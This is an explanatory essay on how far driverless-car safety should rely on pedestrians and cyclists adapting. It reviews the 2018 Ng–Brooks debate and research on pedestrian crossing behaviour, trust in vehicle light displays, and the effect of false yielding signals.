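# How far AI safety should depend on bystanders learning to accommodate machines

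## What are bystanders being asked to learn, and why is it disputed?

A driverless car does all the driving itself within set conditions, such as one mapped part of a city, with no human driver on board. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Most of the people these cars affect are outside them, crossing in front of them, cycling beside them or standing at the kerb. A bystander is someone affected by a machine who doesn't use or own it and never agreed to be near it.

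When a driverless car cannot cope with something bystanders do, engineers can improve the car, or bystanders can change how they behave, what they carry or the street around them. An accommodation is any such change by bystanders that a machine needs to work safely or smoothly. How much accommodation a machine's makers may ask for became a public dispute in the summer of 2018, a few months after an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona.

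### The 2018 dispute

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had run AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, started the dispute. He had a stake in it because he chaired Drive.ai, a start-up that his wife had co-founded and that was about to open a self-driving shuttle service in Frisco, Texas. A reporter from The Verge asked him whether current systems could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never encountered one. Ng thought many teams could manage it at a crosswalk, but added that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said the industry should work with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI to solve the pogo stick problem. He told Bloomberg much the same in a story that the Los Angeles Times carried that August. He compared the cars to trains and school buses, saying that people had learned not to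 stand on railway tracks and drivers had learned to slow down near a school bus because a child may run out.

Ng had already written in *Self-driving cars are here*, an open letter of May 2018, that safety depends on the people around a car as well as the car itself, and that relying on AI alone was unwise. The letter also said that companies should paint their cars a highly visible colour, fit panels that show what the car is doing, and pay for public education. Earlier, while at Baidu, Ng had published an essay in Wired on changing roads and attitudes. Brad Templeton, who has worked on how robots and pedestrians communicate at Google and at the delivery-robot company Starship, discussed its proposals in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. Construction crews would log roadworks before starting them, police directing traffic would get a more reliable way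 to signal to cars, road authorities would paint better lane markings, and cars would get the state of traffic lights more reliably. Only the last proposal, tools to help people understand what a car is about to do, concerned the public at large, whereas by 2018 Ng was asking something of everyone on the street.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, claimed not to believe that Ng had said any of this and mockingly attributed the words to a "Professor Confused". Driverless cars were supposed to end road deaths while fitting into streets as they are. If everyone's behaviour can be changed, Brooks wrote, changing it today would save 35,000 lives a year in the United States and a million worldwide, without driverless cars. Governments could begin by asking people not to drive drunk, but they already ask, and people still do it.

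This is a good argument against making a promise of safety depend on people complying with a request. It is weaker against asking pedestrians for only a modest change, since their own lives give them a motive to comply. Maya Pindeus, whose London start-up models pedestrian behaviour, offered Bloomberg a precedent for public education: Germany and Austria ran campaigns in the 1960s after a run of jaywalking deaths, and German pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Those figures are weak evidence that the campaigns worked, because cars, speed limits, street design and emergency medicine all changed over the same 46 years, and the totals don't separate the campaigns' effect from the rest.

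Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who studies human and artificial intelligence, told Bloomberg that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". He said that if driverless vehicles are safe only when kept entirely apart from pedestrians and human drivers, we already have them in the form of trains. Brooks made a similar point in a postscript about airport trains, which run behind glass walls. When a reader objected that automated trains on London's Docklands Light Railway stop at open platforms, Brooks replied that a staff member rides on each train and controls the doors. Railways are therefore an awkward comparison for Ng. People do stay off the tracks, but railways spend money to keep them off. Tracks are also narrow strips where hardly anyone has other business, whereas people shop and wait for buses on streets.

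Peter Norton, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia, supplied the precedent that worried critics most, car makers' lobbying in the 1920s to make jaywalking an offence. He developed the thought in *Autonorama*, a podcast interview with the cycling journalist Carlton Reid (2021). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was then carrying passengers in Chandler, Arizona, which has very wide streets and almost no pedestrians. To Norton this implied rebuilding towns "around what the vehicle needs instead of around what people need". Waymo now drives in San Francisco, which is full of pedestrians, so its cars no longer need streets like Chandler's. But a polite request to pedestrians can still lead to new laws and rebuilt streets, however good the cars become.

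Templeton took a middle position. His "first law of robocars" is that developers should improve the car to match the world and leave the infrastructure alone. A car that needs altered streets can work only where someone has altered them, and its maker must wait for city governments, though cities change far more slowly than software. He was closer to Ng on pedestrians. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, written after the Verge interview, he argued that pedestrians can and should adapt somewhat, as they have to every form of transport, and that "look both ways" is itself an accommodation. He added the condition that robocars have an absolute duty not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do now, and ought to do better.

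### What is right in Ng's view

No machine can stop instantly. A car with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $vt + v^2/2a$ to stop. According to Ng's letter, driverless cars react in less than a tenth of a second. With a reaction time of a tenth of a second and hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, a driverless car stops from 30 miles an hour in roughly 14 metres. A human driver who takes a second and a half to react needs about 33. Suppose someone runs out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. The human driver hits them at full speed. The driverless car hits them at about 17 miles an hour, which is a large improvement but still leaves pedestrians with a reason not to run out from behind vans.

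The same car could drive more slowly, however, and at 15 miles an hour it stops in under four metres. Templeton doubts that anyone, including pedestrians, wants every robocar to slow to that speed on a 30-mile-an-hour street whenever somebody on the pavement might be about to cross. He may well be right, but that is a judgement about convenience, which can't be made from stopping distances alone.

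Ng is also right that pedestrians and drivers already look out for each other. His critic Brooks described this in an earlier essay about the social side of driverless cars. On a dark country road, Brooks wrote, he would climb into the bushes to let a car go by, since he could not know whether the driver had seen him. Near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, people step off the kerb cautiously, look for a sign that the driver has noticed them, and sometimes wave a patient driver through ahead of them. Pedestrians there accommodate cars, and in return drivers slow down, acknowledge them and wait their turn.

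Hardly anyone disputes that people accommodate machines. The disagreement is over whether bystanders' care adds to what the machine can do or replaces some of it. Replacement is a burden shift, meaning that it moves the cost or duty of preventing harm from a machine's maker or operator to other people. Ng's letter mostly describes added care, but the pogo stick remark, with its "rather than building AI", describes replacement, and critics took it that way. Streetsblog NYC's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* (2018) objected that promoters who had sold the cars as a safety breakthrough were now placing responsibility on the people most exposed to the cars' failures. Uber and Waymo evidently saw the danger, as both told Bloomberg that they aimed to build cars that could handle the world as it is, without depending on changes in human behaviour.

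### Four kinds of demand

To adapt to a machine, bystanders may have to, in increasing order of burden, learn what its signals mean, change how they move, carry a device that makes them detectable, or keep out of its space.

In Frisco, Drive.ai mainly wanted people to learn its cars' signals. Each car had an external display, meaning lights, text or symbols on the outside of a vehicle that show people nearby what it is doing or about to do. A car waiting at a crosswalk might display "Waiting for you to cross". D Magazine, which covered the pilot locally, reported that Ng compared the cars to ambulances and school buses, which people already walk and drive differently around. Pedestrians also have to unlearn the habit of looking for a driver's eyes. Templeton argues that they needn't look, because a car fit to be on the road unsupervised detects everyone reasonably near it, in every direction,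 all the time. It is still hard to tell from the kerb whether the car has correctly predicted what a person is about to do. He expects people to get used to this as they got used to automatic lift doors.

Asking people to change how they move is a bigger request. In 2018 it mostly meant asking them to cross at crosswalks, where painted lines and traffic lights give the software clues that a person is likely to be there. "Be lawful" seems to require only what the law already does, but lawful behavior isn't always easy for the software to handle. As Streetsblog NYC pointed out, every intersection is technically a crosswalk whether or not anyone has painted it, so a person can legally cross at a spot with none of those clues. Ng's letter also asked people to "be considerate of self-driving cars", which goes beyond the law. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety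 offices in the United States, went further than requests and suggested that "new public outreach or even enforcement efforts" might be necessary.

The same demand arose in Britain in 2025, when the government announced plans to fast-track driverless trials and a company involved said that London has seven times more jaywalkers than San Francisco. Adam Tranter objected in *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens* (2025) that the technology must share space with people and not force them to adapt to it. Britain has no general offence of jaywalking, so asking Londoners to obey the law would change very little.

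Proposals that bystanders carry a device first concerned cyclists, whom early driverless systems had trouble detecting and predicting. Streetsblog USA's *Self-Driving Cars Should Accommodate People, Not the Other Way Around* (2017) criticized a Carnegie Mellon engineer who had fitted a bicycle with instruments so that it could signal a car's collision-warning system. He admitted that he would not enjoy riding it every day and hoped the equipment would eventually fit in a phone. The next year, the head of the European bicycle industry's confederation said cyclists might have to carry sensors so that self-driving cars could detect them, according to Streetsblog USA's *Wear a Sensor Everywhere Just to Stay Alive?* (2018). By the time ETA, a British transport association opposed to the idea, published *'Beaconisation' will heap further blame on cyclists and pedestrians* (2021), it was known as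 "beaconisation" and had official backing in the United States.

As a supplement to onboard sensors, such radios could prevent crashes that the sensors alone would not. Streetsblog California's *How Letting Bikes Talk to Cars Can Save Lives* (2024), an opinion piece, explains that each vehicle broadcasts its size, position, speed and direction ten times a second, and others nearby use the message to foresee a collision. Radio works in bad weather and around corners, where a camera has no view. But if a carmaker comes to rely on beacons, a child or visitor without one is worse off than before anyone had them. Other designs don't require people to carry a device. League of Michigan Bicyclists' *B2V Tech* (2022) describes a roadside sign, nicknamed Mr. Blinky, that detected people with cameras and laser sensors and could have alerted vehicles on their behalf. It also reports that the driverless-car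 company Argo AI was trying to do without beacons. Argo and the League of American Bicyclists drew up six guidelines, including that software should treat cyclists as a distinct class of object and expect typical cyclist behaviour.

Keeping out of the areas where machines operate is the heaviest demand on bystanders, and the one Marcus had in mind when he brought up trains. Streetsblog NYC's *Big Auto's Horrifying Vision for Driverless Cars* (2019) highlighted an automotive industry official's suggestion, made to The New York Times, of gates at every street corner that would open periodically to let pedestrians cross. The Times reporter thought this very unlikely. Geofencing instead restricts the cars, confining them to a chosen area while people remain free to walk where they like. It becomes a demand on bystanders only when someone clears them out of that area first.

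The order is approximate. A phone that broadcasts its owner's position in the background may require less effort from her than a detour to the nearest crossing, though she gives up some privacy.

### Late 2026

In 2018 this debate was largely speculation about cars that few people had encountered, but robotaxis are now an everyday sight in many American cities. Waymo's service reached 14 of them in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars still have trouble around construction, as Ng predicted. His 2018 letter singled out construction workers' hand gestures as something no team had a realistic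 plan to interpret reliably. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. Waymo can teach its cars to cope with roadworks, or road crews can start announcing their work to the cars, as Ng proposed when he was at Baidu.

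## How do people on foot behave when a car has no driver?

Brad Templeton expects pedestrians to get used to cars without a driver's eyes to look for. How much they will have to adjust depends on how much they rely on eye contact now, and pedestrians can't see the driver's eyes for most of a car's approach.

### Choosing a gap

A person waiting to cross a road without traffic lights has to judge whether the gap before the next car is long enough. Everyone has a critical gap, the time below which they won't start to cross. Whether a gap is safe depends on the safety margin. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the time between the person finishing the crossing and the next vehicle arriving. A lane 3.5 metres wide takes about 2.7 seconds to cross at a walking pace of 1.3 metres per second. A car 40 metres away at 20 miles an hour arrives after 4.5 seconds, which leaves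 a margin of 1.8 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, the car arrives after 3 seconds and the margin falls to 0.3 seconds.

Pedestrians at the kerb find it hard to see how fast a car is going. They see looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the eye. This rate is roughly $w/(vT^2)$ for a car of width $w$ that travels at speed $v$ and will arrive in $T$ seconds, whether or not it has a driver. If two cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one is farther away and its image grows more slowly, so it looks less urgent. In a 2022 experiment by Tian and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues review, 60 people in a walk-in simulator accepted shorter gaps when the cars came faster, and looming largely explained this.

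A car that is visibly slowing may be about to yield. Tian and colleagues (2023) call braking an implicit signal because it changes the car's movement and other people can also read an intention into it. A wave of the hand is an explicit signal, which only communicates. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians first judge what a vehicle will do from its speed changes, distance, driving style and gap size. Eye contact matters mainly when the vehicle is slow, and people go by its movement at higher speeds, according to research cited in *Development of an Immersive Simulation Platform* (Lévêque, Bellet and colleagues, 2020). If so, the lack of a driver should matter most to pedestrians at car park exits and crowded junctions, where cars move slowly.

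### Hidden drivers

In 2015, California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every self-driving car, so researchers who wanted to study how people react to an empty car had to simulate one. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that seems to run itself. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat, using a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover. He steered with the bottom of the wheel. The team added sensors to the roof and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers to the doors, and timed the car to reach a campus crosswalk just as a pedestrian did.

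Cameras recorded 67 people on foot encountering the car, 49 at the crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle where the researchers were mainly watching cyclists. Only two clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. When the car restarted, some people slowed or stopped and looked for a driver. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that they could see no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

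The study didn't test the same car with a visible driver, so "normal" crossing means what seven researchers judged normal from the videos. It also took place at a university in Silicon Valley, where people are probably more curious about such cars than elsewhere. Still, the driver's seat looked empty on both days, and the trouble came when the car moved oddly. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people coped because they already have practice with drivers they can't see, for instance at night. They also point out that a pedestrian's stare makes human drivers more likely to stop, but doesn't have this effect when software is driving.

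*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) tested a car with a hidden driver in the Netherlands, with 130 people, and compared it with an ordinary car. Groups looked at the hidden-driver car for longer than people walking alone did, but they looked at the ordinary car for less time than people walking alone. The longer looks may reflect curiosity as much as worry.

*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018) reports a more tightly controlled comparison. On a closed road in Delft, 24 people met the same white Toyota Prius 20 times each. Sometimes the man at the wheel paid attention to the road. Sometimes he read a newspaper, or ignored the participant while the car carried "self-driving" signs. In four of the five versions, the passenger was actually driving with a joystick. Participants stepped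 back at the last moment they would still have crossed, and the researchers measured how far away the car was. Distance and time gaps did not differ significantly among the four joystick versions. In the fifth, where the man at the wheel was driving, people accepted shorter time gaps, but the car was also coming faster.

This is good evidence against a large effect of the signs or the inattentive driver, but with 24 people the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a metre or two, because stepping-back distances typically varied by 5 to 10 metres from person to person. Of the 20 participants who gave usable answers, nine thought that a person had driven the car in the normal way every time. No one actually crossed, because the ethics committees ruled it out. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (Qi and Menozzi, 2023) points out that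 most field studies have this limitation and make people gesture instead. Other hidden-driver experiments let people cross, but kept the car slow for safety.

Most of the Delft participants nonetheless said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. Their stepping back didn't show it.

### Virtual streets and questionnaires

In virtual reality, people can misjudge a gap in traffic without getting hurt, and every participant can face the same approaching car. But the results depend on the equipment. Pala, Cavallo and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Street-Crossing Behavior*, found that people crossed more often, started earlier and left shorter safety margins with a headset than in a walk-in simulator. A comparison of two kinds of car within one set-up is therefore more reliable than a measurement of the gap people accept in it.

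In a 2021 study by Dommes and colleagues, 30 people aged 21 to 39 and 30 aged 68 to 81 walked across a simulated two-way street. The driverless cars were easy to recognise and always stopped, while the ordinary cars never stopped. When both lanes had driverless cars, people started later and took longer to cross, especially the younger ones, and particularly when the car braked suddenly at short range. But when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car was approaching in the far lane, people crossed at shorter gaps, and this produced more collisions than any other condition. Both age groups took this risk, but the older group took it much more often.

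So the same people were slow in front of cars that were going to stop and too quick in front of cars that weren't. Their mistake was about the car in the next lane. The driverless cars in the simulation were perfectly reliable, so this isn't quite over-trust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. A human driver who stops to let someone cross can create the same danger. Since only the driverless cars ever yielded, the experiment can't separate the effect of having no driver from the effect of stopping. An average over all the crossings could also hide the danger. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (2026) notes of its own simulated crossings that small changes in an average can mislead when most of the risk lies in a few very close encounters.

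People sometimes sound bolder in questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, asked people whether they would cross in various risky situations. In some scenarios, but not all, people were more willing to cross in front of a fully automated car than a human-driven one. Those who trusted the technology more were also more willing to cross. By contrast, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lagström and Malmsten Lundgren showed 13 people a fake automated car. Most said they would be unwilling to cross if the driver looked inattentive or was missing, but all were willing when they had eye contact with the driver.

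The wording of the question probably accounts for much of this. People asked about fully automated cars may answer from what they have heard about the technology, perhaps that it never gets distracted and always stops, while a question about a driver reading a newspaper makes them think of inattention. On the street, people decide mostly by the speed and distance of the particular car in front of them. In hidden-driver studies, pedestrians don't notice that no driver is visible in roughly 10 to 20% of encounters.

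A wrong answer on a survey also has no consequences. Even in simulators, young adults have made more unsafe choices when they only had to judge a gap in traffic than when they had to walk through it. Survey answers are therefore better evidence of what people believe about driverless cars than of how they will cross.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests how trust in automated trucks affects the decision to cross. They showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked when they would cross. On average, people watched five gaps before choosing to cross and accepted one of about 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk influenced the choice most, and people who trusted the trucks more felt less at risk. A questionnaire that prompts people to think about trust without showing an approaching truck could well push answers towards crossing. The experiment doesn't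 show whether people would treat human-driven trucks differently. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) found that people felt more at risk around automated trucks and timed their crossings more cautiously, but it attributes this largely to the size of the vehicles.

### Real streets

Recordings of ordinary traffic involve no pretence, but researchers don't control what the cars do. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched Argoverse 2, a public collection of driving recordings from six American cities, for moments when a car and a pedestrian were on course to collide within five seconds. They found 411 involving the test car that made the recordings, which has plainly visible sensors, and 2,404 involving other vehicles.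 Pedestrians averaged 1.08 metres per second in the encounters with the test car and 1.28 in the others. They also reacted sooner to changes in speed or direction by the test car than by other vehicles.

People could be walking more slowly because they are cautious about automation. They could equally be responding to how the test car drives, since they have less reason to hurry when a gentle car leaves them more time. Pu and colleagues also report that pedestrians gave way in 46% of encounters with the test car and 37% of those with other cars. These percentages are weaker evidence than the walking speeds because they come from about 30,000 encounters of each kind that the researchers generated with models trained on the recordings.

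Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, tracked 137 pedestrians in Boston and Singapore second by second as they crossed. People tended to speed up when the car loomed quickly or the danger was in front of them, and to slow down when the danger came from behind. The model correctly predicted whether someone would speed up or slow down only 58% of the time, compared with about half by chance, so people's next steps are hard to predict from the movements of the car and the walker alone. Neither set of recordings can show how an empty driver's seat affects people, because a car that gathers data for self-driving research may well have someone sitting in it.

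### Learning from experience

First reactions matter less once people pass driverless cars every day, as many San Franciscans now do. Shahi, Debnath and colleagues warn in *Pedestrian profiling based on road crossing decisions* that people may adapt their behaviour as exposure grows, though their evidence comes from a one-off questionnaire.

In the most direct test of exposure to driverless cars, *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 people walked back and forth over a zebra crossing without traffic lights for 20 minutes. The crossing was on a public road in Guangzhou, in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. The robotaxi company Pony.ai supplied an extra car that drove past repeatedly, with a safety driver who never intervened. Participants rated their trust in driverless cars before and after, and it generally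 rose. It rose more among people who felt comfortable dealing with the cars, but the researchers measured comfort only afterwards, so the 20 minutes of crossing may have produced it.

People who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues think this is because the cars kept responding safely to their mistakes. It would be worrying if pedestrians learned to trust cars this way, but the data don't quite show that they did. The statistical model links carelessness to trust overall, not to its growth during the session, so the careless walkers may simply have arrived more trusting. The cars also behaved safely throughout, and the paper reports ratings of trust, not whether anyone began crossing in shorter gaps.

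People learn from each other as well. Research at Queensland University of Technology found that pedestrians facing automated cars with external displays copied what others did, whether it was sensible or not (QUT, 2024). The effect disappeared once they knew the displays better.

None of these studies followed the same pedestrians for months, so nobody can yet say how much or how quickly behaviour changes. The direction probably depends on what the local cars do. In 140 of 150 test cases in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the automated vehicle waited several seconds after the other person had left its path, while in six it moved in less than a second. People who mostly meet cars that wait have reason to step out sooner, and perhaps to take advantage of them.

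*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Waymo's cars often failed to yield to the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. He recorded more than a dozen failing to yield in a week, which gave him reason not to expect them to stop. A software update can change how a whole fleet behaves at crosswalks overnight, and pedestrians who had learned the old behaviour would then be wrong about every car in the fleet.

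## Can signals on a vehicle teach people when it is safe, and what happens when the signals are wrong?

Pedestrians would depend less on past experience if every car had an external display that showed its next move. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how much people rely on the display. Psychologists studied that kind of reliance in cockpits and control rooms long before driverless cars.

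### Calibrated trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the main errors people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by no longer monitoring it. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people involved.

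In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See developed the theory of trust that most later researchers use. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is how she then acts. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. People can get this wrong by trusting a display as much in heavy rain as on a clear day, by trusting every car because one car did well, or by trusting this week's software because of how last month's behaved.

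People can over-trust a machine because they underestimate how often it fails or how bad a failure would be, according to work cited in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019). A pedestrian with well-calibrated trust would treat a light that is nearly always right as a strong hint, but would still check whether the car was slowing down.

### What the displays show

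Mercedes-Benz built a concept car that projects a crosswalk onto the road, and the Swedish firm Semcon designed one that displays a smile on its front grille. Researchers mostly test bands of light. A band can show that the car is driving itself, has detected someone or is going to yield. People can't guess what a pulsing band means, but they learn it within a few encounters.

Makers want displays partly to replace the driver's wave or nod. Displays could also save time, because a car that has stopped for a hesitant pedestrian has to wait while she decides whether to cross. In most simulator studies, people start to cross sooner when a display shows that the car is yielding, and they say they trust the car more.

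The choice of words matters too. In *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues showed 59 people online videos of a car that displayed "Stopping", "Cross" or nothing, while someone inside waved, made a stop gesture or sat still. People were less sure about crossing when the display read "Cross" and the person in the driver's seat gestured for them to stop. "Stopping" caused less confusion, and a pedestrian can also check it against the car's motion. "Cross" is advice about the whole road, including the next lane, where another car may be coming that won't stop.

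### The light came on and the car kept going

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 60 people aged 18 to 35 in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Each participant decided 50 times whether to cross a single lane in front of a car that came round a blind corner at 30 miles an hour. The consent form explained that a pulsing white band of light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield. In the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times and the car braked each time. In the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car didn't slow down.

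At that speed a car covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds. The lane was 4.19 metres wide and takes 3.2 seconds to cross at an ordinary walking pace, so anyone who set off at that pace when the light came on would still be in the lane when the car arrived. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road when the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the road, and the car hit them. Almost everyone had stopped at the kerb first, and those who walked out did so straight after the light came on. In the earlier trials in which the car drove through without a light, only four of the 53 were on the road as it passed.

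The researchers left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, behavior they considered unrealistic. They report that the results were much the same with these people included.

Other experiments have found much less misuse. Holländer and colleagues gave 18 people a headset and had each of them make 12 decisions about crossing in front of a car that displayed either a green walking figure or a yellow hand. For nine participants, the display contradicted the car's behaviour on the ninth trial, and none of the nine crossed. This is only weakly reassuring, because just four or five of them saw a green figure on a car that wasn't going to stop. If each of them had been as likely to walk out as the people in Leeds, there would still have been an 11 to 17% chance that none of them did. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. They did follow the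 display and kept waiting, but this mistake only delayed them by a few seconds.

A newer experiment from Leeds, *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2026), is harder to explain away. It tested 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 in simulated daylight and darkness. Everyone was told that a cyan light band meant "I am yielding". Once at the end of the daytime trials and once at the end of the night-time trials, the band came on but the car didn't slow down. These 92 false signals led to one collision, with a younger participant, and had no significant effect on whether people crossed.

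The results probably differ because people used the light more in the 2020 experiment. It came on in half of the ordinary trials, and the researchers had made it brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it. In the 2026 experiment it came on in a quarter of the ordinary trials and pulsed more slowly. The car that gave the false signal was also only three seconds behind another car, and most people refused gaps that short anyway. When Lee and colleagues asked participants what information they had used to cross, 33 of the 46 mentioned the car's speed and only five mentioned the display. The 36% in the 2020 experiment therefore shows what can happen when a signal is conspicuous and people have learned to wait for it, and is not a general rate for displays.

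### Signals meant for someone else

A display can mislead people without malfunctioning. A car might light up because it is yielding to another pedestrian farther along the road. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 30 people wearing headsets stood at a kerb, with a car approaching from the right and a queue at a red traffic light on the left. In four trials out of five, the car braked for the participant. In the rest, it braked more gently, drove past and joined the queue. Depending on the block of trials, the car flashed its headlights, pulsed an unfamiliar light band or gave no signal. The signals always began when the braking did, so they accurately indicated braking. Nobody explained the signals to the participants.

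When the car was braking for the queue, it hit people 11 times with flashing headlights, twice with no signal and once with the light band. Each condition had 174 such trials, so the headlights raised the collision rate from about 1% to 6%. All 14 collisions involved the same five people, which suggests that a few participants relied heavily on the headlights while most did not.

British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although the Highway Code advises against it. Pedestrians already take a flash to mean "after you", so a maker might choose this signal to avoid teaching them a new one. But the car in the experiment was only slowing down. The unfamiliar band was safer largely because people ignored it, and they were no more likely to cross early with it than with no signal.

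Participants became more careful as the trials went on. Lee and colleagues relate this to a comparison of Malaysian and British drivers. Malaysian drivers, who see more unreliable turn signals, pay more attention to how other cars move, whereas British drivers rely heavily on the signals.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may be meant for someone else. This is sensible, but a pedestrian who follows the advice can't act on the light until she has worked out whom the car is stopping for, and she will mostly have to judge that from its braking.

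### How trust falls and recovers

After every trial, participants in the 2020 experiment rated their trust in the car from 1 to 10. When the light came on and the car didn't stop, average ratings fell to around 2. They rose again in the next trials, though not quite to their earlier level. Participants in Holländer and colleagues' study regained their trust just as fast. Afterwards, seven of the nine who had seen a wrong display said the car had behaved as they expected.

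Quick recovery isn't necessarily a mistake, because a light that has been right 18 times out of 19 is still useful. Whether people start to check the light matters more, and the 2020 experiment tested this with a second false signal on the last trial. Half the participants were used to a light that came on a second before the car braked, and half to one that came on a second after. The researchers expected the early light to make people more careless. The timing made no difference on the first false signal, when ten of 28 people in the early group and nine of 25 in the late group were on the road. On the second, nobody in the early group was on the road, but five people in the late group were.

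Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that an early light gives people time to see whether the car really slows down, while people must either act on a late one immediately or ignore it. They call this speculation, and the numbers are small. If they are right, one bad experience can teach people to check what the car is doing, provided the signal comes early enough.

Repeated errors pushed trust in a car's light display below its starting level in an experiment by Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*. They showed 19 younger people and 17 people aged 65 to 77 videos of a car driving through a car park at 15 kilometres an hour, with a light bar in its windscreen. Trust averaged 4.75 out of 7 at the start and 5.32 after 18 trials with correct signals. It fell to 4.04 after 18 more trials, in which a third of the signals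 were wrong. The experiment ended there, without testing whether trust would recover. Older people trusted the display more throughout, and their opinion of its usefulness fell less after the errors.

This worried the researchers because older people react and walk more slowly. But the researchers reported only ratings, and half the errors posed no danger to the pedestrian. In the 2026 experiment, where people walked, no older participant was hit after any of the 34 false signals they faced. So there is some evidence that older people are more forgiving of a faulty display, but not yet that they are more likely to walk into the road because of one.

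The information on a display may also affect how well people calibrate their trust. *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) compared a light that showed only that the car was driving itself with a display that also showed when it was going to yield. When the car failed to yield, people who had seen only the first kind were more likely to end up in its path. Trust again fell and soon recovered. A light that is on whenever the car drives itself may make people think well of the car, but it doesn't show whether the car is about to yield, whereas people used to a yielding signal can at least notice that it hasn't come on.

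People can only draw conclusions from a dark display if they know that the car has one and that it works. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to displays that stay off. On a real street, a dark display might mean that the car isn't going to stop, that its light has failed or that an ordinary driver is at the wheel.

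### A display that is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose a woman meets 1,000 cars a year whose displays show that they are yielding to her, and one of these signals is false. If she relies on the display alone, she steps in front of a car that isn't yielding about once a year. If she also checks that the car is slowing, and misses only one false signal in 50, she makes that mistake about once in 50 years. The car may still brake hard when she steps out, so these figures measure her exposure to danger, not her chance of injury.

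A bystander's exposure is $e \times m$, where $e$ is the share of signals that are false and $m$ is the share of those she fails to notice. Engineers can reduce $e$, but $m$ depends on her.

| Display is right | False signals | Steps out if she checks | Steps out if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 10 a year | once in 5 years | 10 times a year |
| 99.9% of the time | 1 a year | once in 50 years | once a year |
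| 99.99% of the time | 1 in 10 years | once in 500 years | once in 10 years |

A better display always helps if her behaviour stays the same. But suppose she checks when the display is right 99% of the time and stops checking when it is right 99.9% of the time. She then steps out on a false signal once a year instead of once every five years, so she is in five times as much danger even though the display makes a tenth as many errors. Even if she still checks sometimes, missing one false signal in five instead of one in 50 is enough to cancel out the tenfold improvement. In the 2020 experiment, more than a third of the participants walked out at the first false signal.

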